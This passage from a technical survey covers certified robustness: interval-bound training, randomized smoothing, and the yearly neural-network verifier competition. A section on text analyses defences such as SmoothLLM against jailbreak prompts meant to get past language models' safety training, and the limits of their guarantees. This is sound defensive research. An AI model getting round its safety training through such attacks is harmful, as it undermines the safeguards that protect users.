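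Verifiers can also get past the convex relaxation barrier on existing networks. Branch and bound does this by splitting the problem into cases, and each split turns an unstable ReLU into a linear function. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter relaxation of single neurons, and a fast verifier built on it outperformed the best possible verifier limited by the barrier.

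### Training against the worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct label scores low compared with the others. Adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated as an optimisation problem, searches for the permitted change to each picture that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the altered picture. The search may miss a change that raises the loss further, so the method can underestimate the worst-case loss.

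Certified training overestimates the loss that the worst permitted change to a picture could cause. For each training picture, it computes bounds on the network's scores over the whole box of permitted changes. It then calculates the loss using the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label, and trains the network to reduce that loss. Suppose the bounds for a picture of a cat are 2 to 5 for "cat" and 1 to 3 for "dog". The loss is calculated from scores of 2 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", as if the network had misclassified the picture, and the usual formula gives log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. If training raises the lowest "cat" score to 1 above the highest "dog" score, the loss falls to about 0.31 and the network is provably robust around that picture.

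In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used linear programs to train classifiers whose robustness can be proved. Every linear program that minimises a quantity has a dual program, and any permitted solution to the dual gives a lower bound on that minimum. They could therefore get a valid bound without solving either program. They computed the dual variables in a single backward pass through the network, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training. Salman and colleagues later showed that this calculation and CROWN are the same procedure with different slopes.

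Also in 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues returned to plain intervals. If the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre c and half-width r, the weighted sums lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values, and b the constants. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range. This takes about two multiplications per weight instead of one. Researchers call both the calculation and the training method interval bound propagation, or IBP.

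IBP was hard to get working. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how Gowal and colleagues had to raise ε from zero over hundreds of passes through the training data while gradually shifting from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. In 2020, CROWN-IBP combined interval bounds for the inner layers with CROWN for the last one. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by choosing starting weights that kept the intervals from growing explosively.

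The leading methods for ordinary ReLU networks combine an underestimate of the worst-case loss with an overestimate. SABR, from 2023, finds an adversarial example and propagates intervals for a small box around it rather than for the whole region. MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. Neither method's training loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks each test image over the full region after training. Only images that pass count towards certified accuracy.

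Even a small share of the IBP loss can be enough to train a network whose robustness can be proved. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tried IBP loss weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the weight fell, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Their method, AD-CERT, replaces the adversarial part of the mixed loss with a term that trains the new network to match, on the altered picture, the scores that an adversarially trained teacher network gives the original.

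### Why looser bounds can train better

Melis and colleagues note that, in practice, training methods based on tighter linear bounds consistently do worse than IBP, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case. They cite two explanations from earlier research.

Nikola Jovanović and colleagues argued that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and so harder to minimise. CROWN's rule for choosing slopes shows how this can happen. When the second ReLU is ReLU(x), the rule picks a slope of 1 and the upper limit on y is 1. If that ReLU is changed slightly to ReLU(x − 0.01), its input ranges from −1.01 to 0.99 and the rule picks a slope of 0. The upper limit then jumps to 2, although the true maximum has moved only to 1.01. Training that adjusts weights in small steps cannot make good use of a limit that jumps like this, whereas interval limits change gradually with the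 weights.

Yuhao Mao and colleagues attributed the success of IBP to its effect on the network being trained. Interval bounds are wide when large terms nearly cancel, as the two ReLUs in the example do. A network can achieve a low IBP loss only if its weights avoid most of this cancellation, so intervals describe such a network fairly accurately. Interval bounds can therefore be loose for an arbitrary network but tight for one trained with them, and the tightness at the end of training is what matters.

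Penalising cancellation heavily also restricts the network and lowers its accuracy, because cancellation is one way a network represents complicated functions. The mixed losses penalise it less and leave some of the remaining verification work to branch and bound.

### Certified accuracy since 2020

The usual tests are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 64 by 64 colour pictures in 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 means that every colour value can change by up to 2 on its scale of 0 to 255. The next table gives certified accuracy, with ordinary accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

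| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, 2020–21 | 53.97 (71.52) | 33.38 (46.29) | 17.93 (25.62) |
| IBP with better starting weights, 2021 | 52.85 (66.84) | 34.97 (48.94) | 17.87 (25.92) |
| SABR, 2023 | 62.84 (79.24) | 35.13 (52.38) | 20.46 (28.85) |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 | 63.24 (80.11) | 35.44 (53.35) | 26.09 (37.56) |
| MTL-IBP as retuned by Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | 64.54 (79.87) | 35.27 (54.18) | 30.67 (39.75) |
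| AD-CERT, 2026 | 65.08 (79.21) | 35.84 (53.69) | 28.19 (40.06) |
| MTL-IBP networks in the 2026 verifier competition | 66.04 (83.54) | 35.49 (57.19) | 27.81 (41.21) |

Konstantin Kaulen supplied the competition networks, and Ladner and colleagues published the figures for them. Since 2020, certified accuracy has risen by about ten points at the two smaller radii. At 8/255 it has risen by about two, although ordinary accuracy at that radius has risen by eleven.

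Some of the apparent progress comes from better tuning. Kaulen and colleagues used the same automated search to find good training settings for four methods. With its new settings, CROWN-IBP reached 60.94 per cent at 2/255, with 76.33 per cent ordinary accuracy, far above its original figures. At 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.35 per cent, about as good as the best result in the table. Repeated training runs varied by up to half a point, so the differences among the newer results at that radius mean little.

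The figures are probably also too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that others could compare the results, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using separate images to choose the settings. Every method did worse at 2/255, and they concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overstated performance on new images.

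All these networks use ReLUs, but SortNet, which has a different design, does better at 8/255. None of its outputs can change by more than the largest change to any input. If the correct label leads by more than 2ε, no permitted change can overturn it, so a single run of the network proves robustness for that image. Melis and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 40.39 per cent and its ordinary accuracy as 54.84 per cent. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this type the unquestioned state of the art at that radius. The plateau near 35 per cent is therefore a limit of training ReLU networks with interval bounds, not of the task. SortNet has no such advantage at 2/255, where its certified accuracy is 56.94 per cent.

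At the small radius, 2/255, verifier timeouts limit how much robustness can be proved. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six competition networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ended without an answer. A wider CIFAR-10 network trained for 2/255 had the most timeouts, 1,433. Its certified accuracy is 60.28 per cent, below the standard network's 66.04 per cent. But if every picture that timed out were robust, the wider network would reach 74.61 per cent and the standard one 72.62, so it is unclear which is more robust. At 8/255, fewer than 1.4 per cent of the pictures timed out, so a perfect verifier would change little.

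### The cost in ordinary accuracy

At 8/255, the competition network mislabels 43 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Ordinarily trained networks mislabel well under 10 per cent, but they are easy to fool. Adversarially trained networks are a fairer comparison, and Melis and colleagues provide one, since the adversarially trained teachers in AD-CERT have the same architecture as the students.

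| Radius on CIFAR-10 | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

The attack is AutoAttack, a standard suite of search methods. "About 0" means the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

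The teachers do better than the students on ordinary pictures and under the strongest attacks in routine use, so someone who expects only known attacks would have good reason to choose the teacher, even at the larger radius. The student is proved to resist every attack within the stated radius on the certified pictures, including future attacks. That guarantee has some value, because adversarially trained networks have sometimes failed against stronger attacks developed later. But at 8/255 the student's accuracy on ordinary pictures is 20 points lower than the teacher's, and few applications could accept a classifier that is wrong almost half the time.

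Better verifiers would not remove this loss of accuracy. At 8/255, the student resists attack on 36.69 per cent of the pictures and is proved robust on 35.84 per cent, so a better verifier could add less than one percentage point. Further progress has to come from the network or its training. The loss is smaller at small radii, and on TinyImageNet the student's ordinary accuracy is less than seven points below its teacher's. Kaulen and colleagues still call improving this trade-off crucial to making certified training applicable in practice.

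### Whether small pixel changes are the right requirement

A more basic objection is that the property does not correspond to a realistic threat. Even the one-pixel change to the traffic light that Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduced lies outside a radius of 8/255, because it changes that pixel by much more than eight steps. Most pictures of a sign with a sticker on it, or of the same street in fog or from a slightly different angle, also fall outside that radius. An attacker who can edit the picture has no reason to stop at eight steps, and accidental changes are rarely small at every pixel.

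A certified accuracy of 66 per cent means that the classifier labelled 66 per cent of the test pictures correctly and was proved robust on each of them. For new pictures, the figure is a statistical estimate that is reliable only if they resemble the test set.

The argument for the benchmark is that it tests methods that also work on inputs other than pixels. CROWN needs only a network and a range for each input. α,β-CROWN, which certifies these classifiers, also settled all the ACAS Xu problems and handles controllers whose inputs are physical quantities. This transfer is a good defence of the research, but a certified accuracy at 2/255 is not evidence that a camera system is safe, because it covers only small changes to pixel values.

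Some researchers have tried to specify more realistic changes. In MetaRoom, a benchmark in the verifier competition, a classifier must give the same one of 20 labels as a camera inside a room shifts forwards or turns sideways. The benchmark uses a dense three-dimensional scan of each scene to compute the picture from any nearby position. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. The competition version turns each movement into a range for every pixel and lets the pixels vary independently. This makes the proof harder than the original requirement demands, because the verifier must also rule out errors on many pictures that no camera movement could produce.

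Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, check robustness across all inputs instead of only around chosen pictures. No useful classifier can give the same label to every pair of nearby inputs, because its classes must border each other somewhere. They therefore require matching labels only when the network is confident about both inputs. Their tool follows two inputs through the network together and bounds the difference between them, which is much harder than following one. The previous best method could handle about 15 ReLUs. Theirs handled networks with a layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, including a particle classifier in use at CERN and a network that recognises human activities from wearable sensors.

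## Randomized smoothing: statistical certificates for large image models

Classifiers trained with interval bounds work on pictures of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The standard test for larger pictures is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph has 150,528 colour values. Randomized smoothing gives certificates at this size because it uses only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common prediction.

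Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues introduced the idea in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy adds noise to a computation so that the result barely depends on any one person's record. They treated pixels as the records, so that a small change to the picture would barely affect the result. Their guarantee was looser than necessary, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tightest possible guarantee for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

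### The vote and its radius

Take any classifier f and a picture x whose colour values run from 0 to 1. Add to each value an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and note which label f gives. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give under this noise. If that label has probability at least p, and p is more than a half, then g gives the same label to every picture within a distance

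R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. The distance is Euclidean: square the change to each colour value, add up the squares and take the root. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation within a radius of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. Changing all three colour values of one pixel by the full 255 steps moves the image a distance of √3, or about 1.73. A certified radius of 2 therefore rules out every one-pixel attack, including the green pixel on the traffic light.

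To see why the formula holds, suppose f labels at least a share p of the noisy copies of x as "cat", and an attacker shifts x by δ. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ too. We know nothing else about f, so we must assume the worst possible arrangement of its labels for this shift. The shift makes points far along the direction of δ more likely and points far in the opposite direction less likely. The "cat" share therefore falls most if f assigns the label "cat" only to points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, the side the cloud is moving away from.

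This leaves a problem in one dimension. For the "cat" side to hold a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, the "cat" share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

which stays above a half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, at |δ| = σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible if p is all we know, because f might really have this flat boundary.

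### How many copies to vote on

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label appears. They use the count to calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the bound is below a half, the procedure abstains.

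A unanimous vote does not show that p = 1. If all n copies agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius as follows for σ = 0.5:

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

When the vote is unanimous, going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as much computation and adds about 0.26 to the radius. Extra copies help even less when the vote is not unanimous. If 99,000 out of 100,000 agree, the radius is about 1.15, and knowing p exactly would raise it only to 1.16.

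Adding more noise is the other way to get a larger radius, but it also obscures the image. Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and had an ordinary accuracy of 67 per cent. For a radius of 3.0 they needed σ = 1, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44 per cent.

### ImageNet results since 2019

The theorem holds for any classifier f, but the radius is useful only if f can recognise noisy images, and a network trained on clean images usually can't. Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy images. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The same proof applies because the two networks together are also a classifier.

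Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) made this work well in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* with two networks that other researchers had trained for other purposes. The denoiser was a 552-million-parameter diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and the classifier had 305 million parameters. They ran the diffusion model for a single step because the full process tends to add realistic details that were not in the original image.

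At high noise, even one denoising step can change an image's class. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced FT-CADIS, which fine-tunes the classifier only on denoised images it still classifies correctly and adjusts about 1 per cent of its parameters. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) instead proposed training on the noise that causes the classifier the most error. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) introduced rRCM, a single network that denoises and classifies in one pass.

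The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at four Euclidean radii. The same classifier's ordinary accuracy is in brackets where the papers list it.

| Method | Test pictures | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise, 2019 | 500 | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 19 (57) | 12 (44) |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |
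| FT-CADIS, 2024 | 1,000 | 71.9 (81.1) | 60.1 (77.0) | 39.4 (66.2) | – |
| rRCM, largest version, 2025 | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | – |
| Training on the worst noise, 2025 | 100 | 74 (79) | 64 (79) | 40 (68) | 29 (68) |

Most of the progress at radius 0.5 came in one jump in 2022, and later work has mainly improved results at larger radii. The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 test images. The margin of error is therefore about nine points either way, and the lead over FT-CADIS could easily be due to chance.

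The rows also slightly overstate the methods' performance, because researchers pick the best noise level separately for each radius, while someone who deploys a classifier has to choose one. With σ = 0.25, the 2022 system certifies 71.1 per cent of pictures at radius 0.5 and none at 1.0, because even a unanimous vote can't prove a radius that large at that noise level. With σ = 1, it certifies 50 per cent at 0.5 and 29.5 per cent at 2.0. Its classifier gets 88.6 per cent of clean pictures right without smoothing, but 60 per cent after smoothing with σ = 1.

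Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation pictures this way would take more than 1,500 processor-hours. Lei and colleagues timed several methods on newer hardware. A version of the 2022 system took 3 minutes 52 seconds per picture with 10,000 copies, and a variant that denoises repeatedly and votes on the results took over 52 minutes. Their own base model took 6 seconds with 10,000 copies, and a larger one took 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000.

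Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each picture, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per picture and reached 65 per cent accuracy. The procedure abstained on 12 per cent of pictures with 100 copies and on 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can raise the abstention rate by altering a picture until the vote is nearly tied. The smoothed classifier's true answer stays the same inside the certified radius, but a small sample can no longer identify it.

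### What kind of guarantee this is

A smoothing certificate covers g, the vote over all possible noise, but not the underlying network f, which may be as fragile as any other network. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the vote and accept its lower accuracy. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN instead prove properties of the network itself.

An unlucky sample may also produce a false certificate, in up to one in a thousand runs at 99.9 per cent confidence. With 100,000 agreeing copies and σ = 0.5, this risk can be cut to one in a billion without using more copies, and the radius only shrinks from 1.91 to 1.77. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy depended little on the confidence level. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method without this uncertainty, considers even one in a thousand unacceptable where security is critical and says, contrary to the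 calculation above, that lowering the rate takes many more copies. An attacker can't exploit the sampling error if the defender draws fresh noise after receiving the picture.

The method scales because it treats f as a black box. It doesn't need access to the weights, assumes nothing about the layers, and takes the same number of runs whether f has a thousand parameters or a billion. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported that no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images. The drawback is that the certificate must allow for the worst classifier consistent with the votes, even if the real one is far more stable.

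### Limits for other kinds of change

The formula for the certified radius R does not contain the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues saw this as an advantage for large images, which stay recognisable under more noise than small ones. The advantage holds when the change to an image is measured by Euclidean distance, but not when the limit applies to each colour value separately, as it usually does in work on bound propagation.

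If each of an image's d colour values changes by up to ε, the image moves a Euclidean distance of at most ε√d. A certified Euclidean radius of R therefore guarantees protection against all such changes only up to ε = R/√d.

For small pictures, this is competitive when the allowed changes are also small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by up to 2/255 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of at most 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.5, which covers such changes, with 91.2 per cent ordinary accuracy. Their certified accuracy roughly equals the best from interval-based training, and their ordinary accuracy is more than seven points higher, though their classifier was trained on a much larger collection of pictures. At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74, and smoothing falls behind.

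On ImageNet, protection against changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value requires a radius of 3.04, just beyond the last column of the table. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of a third of 1/255 in every value, which is too small for an image file to store.

Other noise distributions would not help much. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that any noise distribution that protects all base classifiers against changes of up to ε per value must have a variance that grows at least in proportion to dε² in 99 per cent of the pixels, where d is the number of values in the image. In a large enough image, that noise obscures the content. Kumar and colleagues likewise concluded in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that Gaussian noise is already essentially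 the best choice as the number of pixels grows. Both results concern certificates that use only the votes, so a method that uses the network's internal structure could still do better.

The radius is also limited when distance is Euclidean. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound of about 5/√d times the typical length of the noise. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d, so the limit is roughly 5σ for images of any size.

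### Text and prompts

Gaussian noise can't be added to words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that a language model reads items from a fixed vocabulary, with no values in between. Researchers instead hide or delete words at random, run the classifier on each altered text, and take a vote over the outputs.

A simple version shows why the certificate holds. It hides each word with probability 0.9 in many copies of the text, and the classifier votes on each copy. If an attacker replaces k words, all of them are hidden in a share 0.9^k of the copies, where the classifier receives the same input as it would without the attack. The attack can therefore change the winning label's share of the votes by at most 1 − 0.9^k. A label that had 95 per cent of the votes keeps its majority after any five replacements, since 0.95 − (1 − 0.59)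 = 0.54, but a sixth could overturn it. However, the classifier has to work with about nine in ten words missing.

*AdaptDel* (2025) refines the idea by deleting more from long texts than from short ones, and estimates each certificate from 4,000 samples. Like the certificates for images, these hold with a stated probability for every attack within a set limit, which here is a number of edits. But they cover only classifiers and small edits. Rewriting a whole request to get a harmful answer from a chatbot involves far more changes than they allow.

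SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and goes with the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formally states SmoothLLM's guarantee, which assumes that the attacker's text is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the text's characters change. One can calculate the chance α that the attack fails on a single copy from k, the length of the text and the number of changes, and then use α to calculate the chance that it fails on at least half of the copies.

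With ten copies, the defence works 99.4 per cent of the time if α is 0.8, but only 15 per cent of the time if α is 0.3. The value of α depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses. This theorem covers only attacks already known to be fragile, whereas the image theorem covers all small changes and uses a value of p that the defender measures.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that SmoothLLM's assumption, that an attack always fails once at least k characters change, rarely holds. In its experiments with two kinds of jailbreak, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping to zero at some k. The paper uses a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and fits the parameters to data. This gives a more realistic estimate of how well SmoothLLM handles those attacks, but does not certify it against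 new ones.

Smoothing is easier to apply to models that take images as well as text than to text-only models, because Gaussian noise can be added to the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to these models and reports certified robustness against jailbreak-style attacks. The obstacle is computing time, since each certificate requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples and these models can take a long time to produce a single answer.

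### Cheaper certificates and the search for users

Much of the work in 2026 aims to reduce the computation required, usually by weakening the guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the runs with a formula that treats the network as roughly linear near the picture. It reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. However, the method counts votes drawn from the approximation, not from the network, so the confidence interval does not include the approximation's error.

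In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explicitly give up guarantees for individual pictures in order to run the model fewer times. They use a sample of typical pictures to tune a quick test that decides from one noisy copy whether to approve a prediction. On ImageNet, at the small radius of 0.14, the test approved 56 per cent of pictures, compared with 70 per cent for full smoothing. It cut the number of runs from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 only determine the label. The method guarantees that, on average over future pictures, at most 5 per cent are approved after an attack has changed the label. This may suit a service that handles millions of pictures.

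No publicly documented product appears to use randomized smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it as "often too expensive for deployment", and Lin and colleagues also name the amount of computation it requires as the obstacle. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) comes closest to an application, testing the method on detectors of malicious network traffic. A company could be using smoothing without saying so, and research papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do. But difficulty of implementation is unlikely to have kept it out of products, because Cohen and colleagues released their code in 2019, and the version by Carlini and colleagues takes fewer than 15 lines once the two networks are in place.

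## The yearly verifier competition: how large the provable networks became

Verifiers have to analyze a network's weights and randomized smoothing doesn't, so network size limits verifiers much more. The best evidence of how large a network they can handle comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where research groups have run their tools on shared problems every year since 2020.

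### From a friendly comparison to a ranking

The first contest had no winner. Eight teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*). These differences made it impossible to compare running times fairly.

In 2021 the organisers introduced common file formats and began running every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team chooses a machine with or without a graphics processor. The main options each cost roughly three dollars an hour in 2022.

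A benchmark in the contest is a set of related problems, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. Under the 2026 rules, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up each tool's scores. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Faster tools earned bonus points in the early years, but since 2025 a tool only has to finish within the time limit.

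| Year | Tools | Scored benchmarks | Largest network (parameters) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 855,600 | none declared |
| 2021 | 12 | 8 | 42 million, many of them zero | α,β-CROWN |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2025 | 7 | 25 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2026 | 13 | 30 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |

All the teams used CPUs in 2020. By 2022, the top three ran branch and bound on GPUs. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on GPU-based branch and bound combined with bound propagation. In 2026, the three tools that ran without a GPU came ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

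The largest network in the competition has been VGG-16, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, since 2022. The competition has mainly added more problems and more kinds of network in that time.

### A common language for specifications

The contest's networks are in ONNX, a standard format for trained models. The specifications are in VNN-LIB, a text format for stating the conditions a counterexample must meet. For example, Property 3 of the aircraft networks is written as limits on the five inputs, followed by the condition that would violate the property, which is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

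*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) addresses serious gaps in the first version of VNN-LIB. That version had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It didn't let users specify whether a verifier should treat numbers as exact or as the rounded values a computer uses. It also assumed a single network with one input and one output.

People who proposed benchmarks had to work around these limits by changing their networks. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak wanted to check a controller for a taxiing aircraft against bounds that depend on the controller's inputs, so they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. A group working on power grids built the physical constraints into the network because VNN-LIB had no sines or cosines. Other researchers merged several networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object to this because the verified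 file then differs from the files that run in the product.

The VNN-LIB 2.0 format allows several networks in one query and requires a declared number type. Its designers also defined it formally and checked the definition for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. In 2026, every benchmark in the regular track, the main part of the contest, had a version in the new format. Four benchmarks in the smaller extended track came only in that format, and two to five of the 13 tools scored on each.

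### The 2026 results

The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the tool teams voted to include. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the problems, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Five benchmarks of image classifiers contained 190 of the 209 problems it failed to decide correctly.

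One benchmark strongly affects the overall percentage. It contributes 1,080 problems, nearly a third of the total, about networks with only about 4,000 parameters. These networks classify sentences that a separate model has already turned into 30 numbers each, and the proofs do not cover that model. α,β-CROWN decided all of these problems and 91 per cent of those in the rest of the track.

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks, in order of their largest network.

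| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
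| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the number of parameters misleads

VGG-16, the largest network in the table, has no undecided problems, while the vision transformers, which are among the smallest, have the most. One reason is that the problems differ in how much of the input may change. The VGG-16 problems allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values of a photograph.

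The first layer of VGG-16 applies 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, and produces about 3.2 million numbers. If only one pixel of the photograph can change, at most 576 of those numbers can change. The effect spreads in later layers, but a large part of the early network stays fixed, so the verifier has fewer ReLUs to split on.

Problems that allow changes to the whole photograph are harder, and Brix and colleagues listed them as a remaining challenge for networks of this size. By 2026, α,β-CROWN could prove all 18 VGG-16 properties in the contest, while the next best tool proved 16. However, Ladner and colleagues do not state how many of the 18 involve changes to more than a few pixels.

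The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Most of the weights are zero, because James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, stacked many small separate calculations into one large network that ordinary tools could read.

The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformers, deliberately made them small. They have two or three layers, whereas ordinary vision transformers have a dozen or more and tens of millions of parameters. The team also replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. The networks classify only 60 to 62 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Even with networks this small and changes to each pixel value limited to 1/255, α,β-CROWN could not decide 77 of the 200 problems in 100 seconds each. Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because they multiply computed values together and use exponentials.

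The choice of pictures also affects the results. For the transformers, the team removed every picture for which an attack found a counterexample or a basic version of CROWN found a proof. The 123 proofs out of 200 therefore measure success on hard cases, not the share of all pictures that the networks classify robustly. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the team removed the pictures with easy proofs but kept some with counterexamples.

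Removing pictures with easily found counterexamples also makes a verifier's mistakes harder to notice. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and took first place on that benchmark. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark excluded the pictures where one was easy to find, and ACT gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks.

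ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but has more ReLUs that could be on or off. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends partly on how the network is written.

### What a simple tool can do

SuperSimple, the intentionally minimal tool that never splits a problem, decided 1,551 of the 3,373 problems (46 per cent), which gives a rough idea of how many are now routine. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many.

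A standard attack can usually disprove a false property, but most of the proofs in the contest need more advanced methods. This is partly because some proposers had removed the problems that CROWN alone could prove. SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet.

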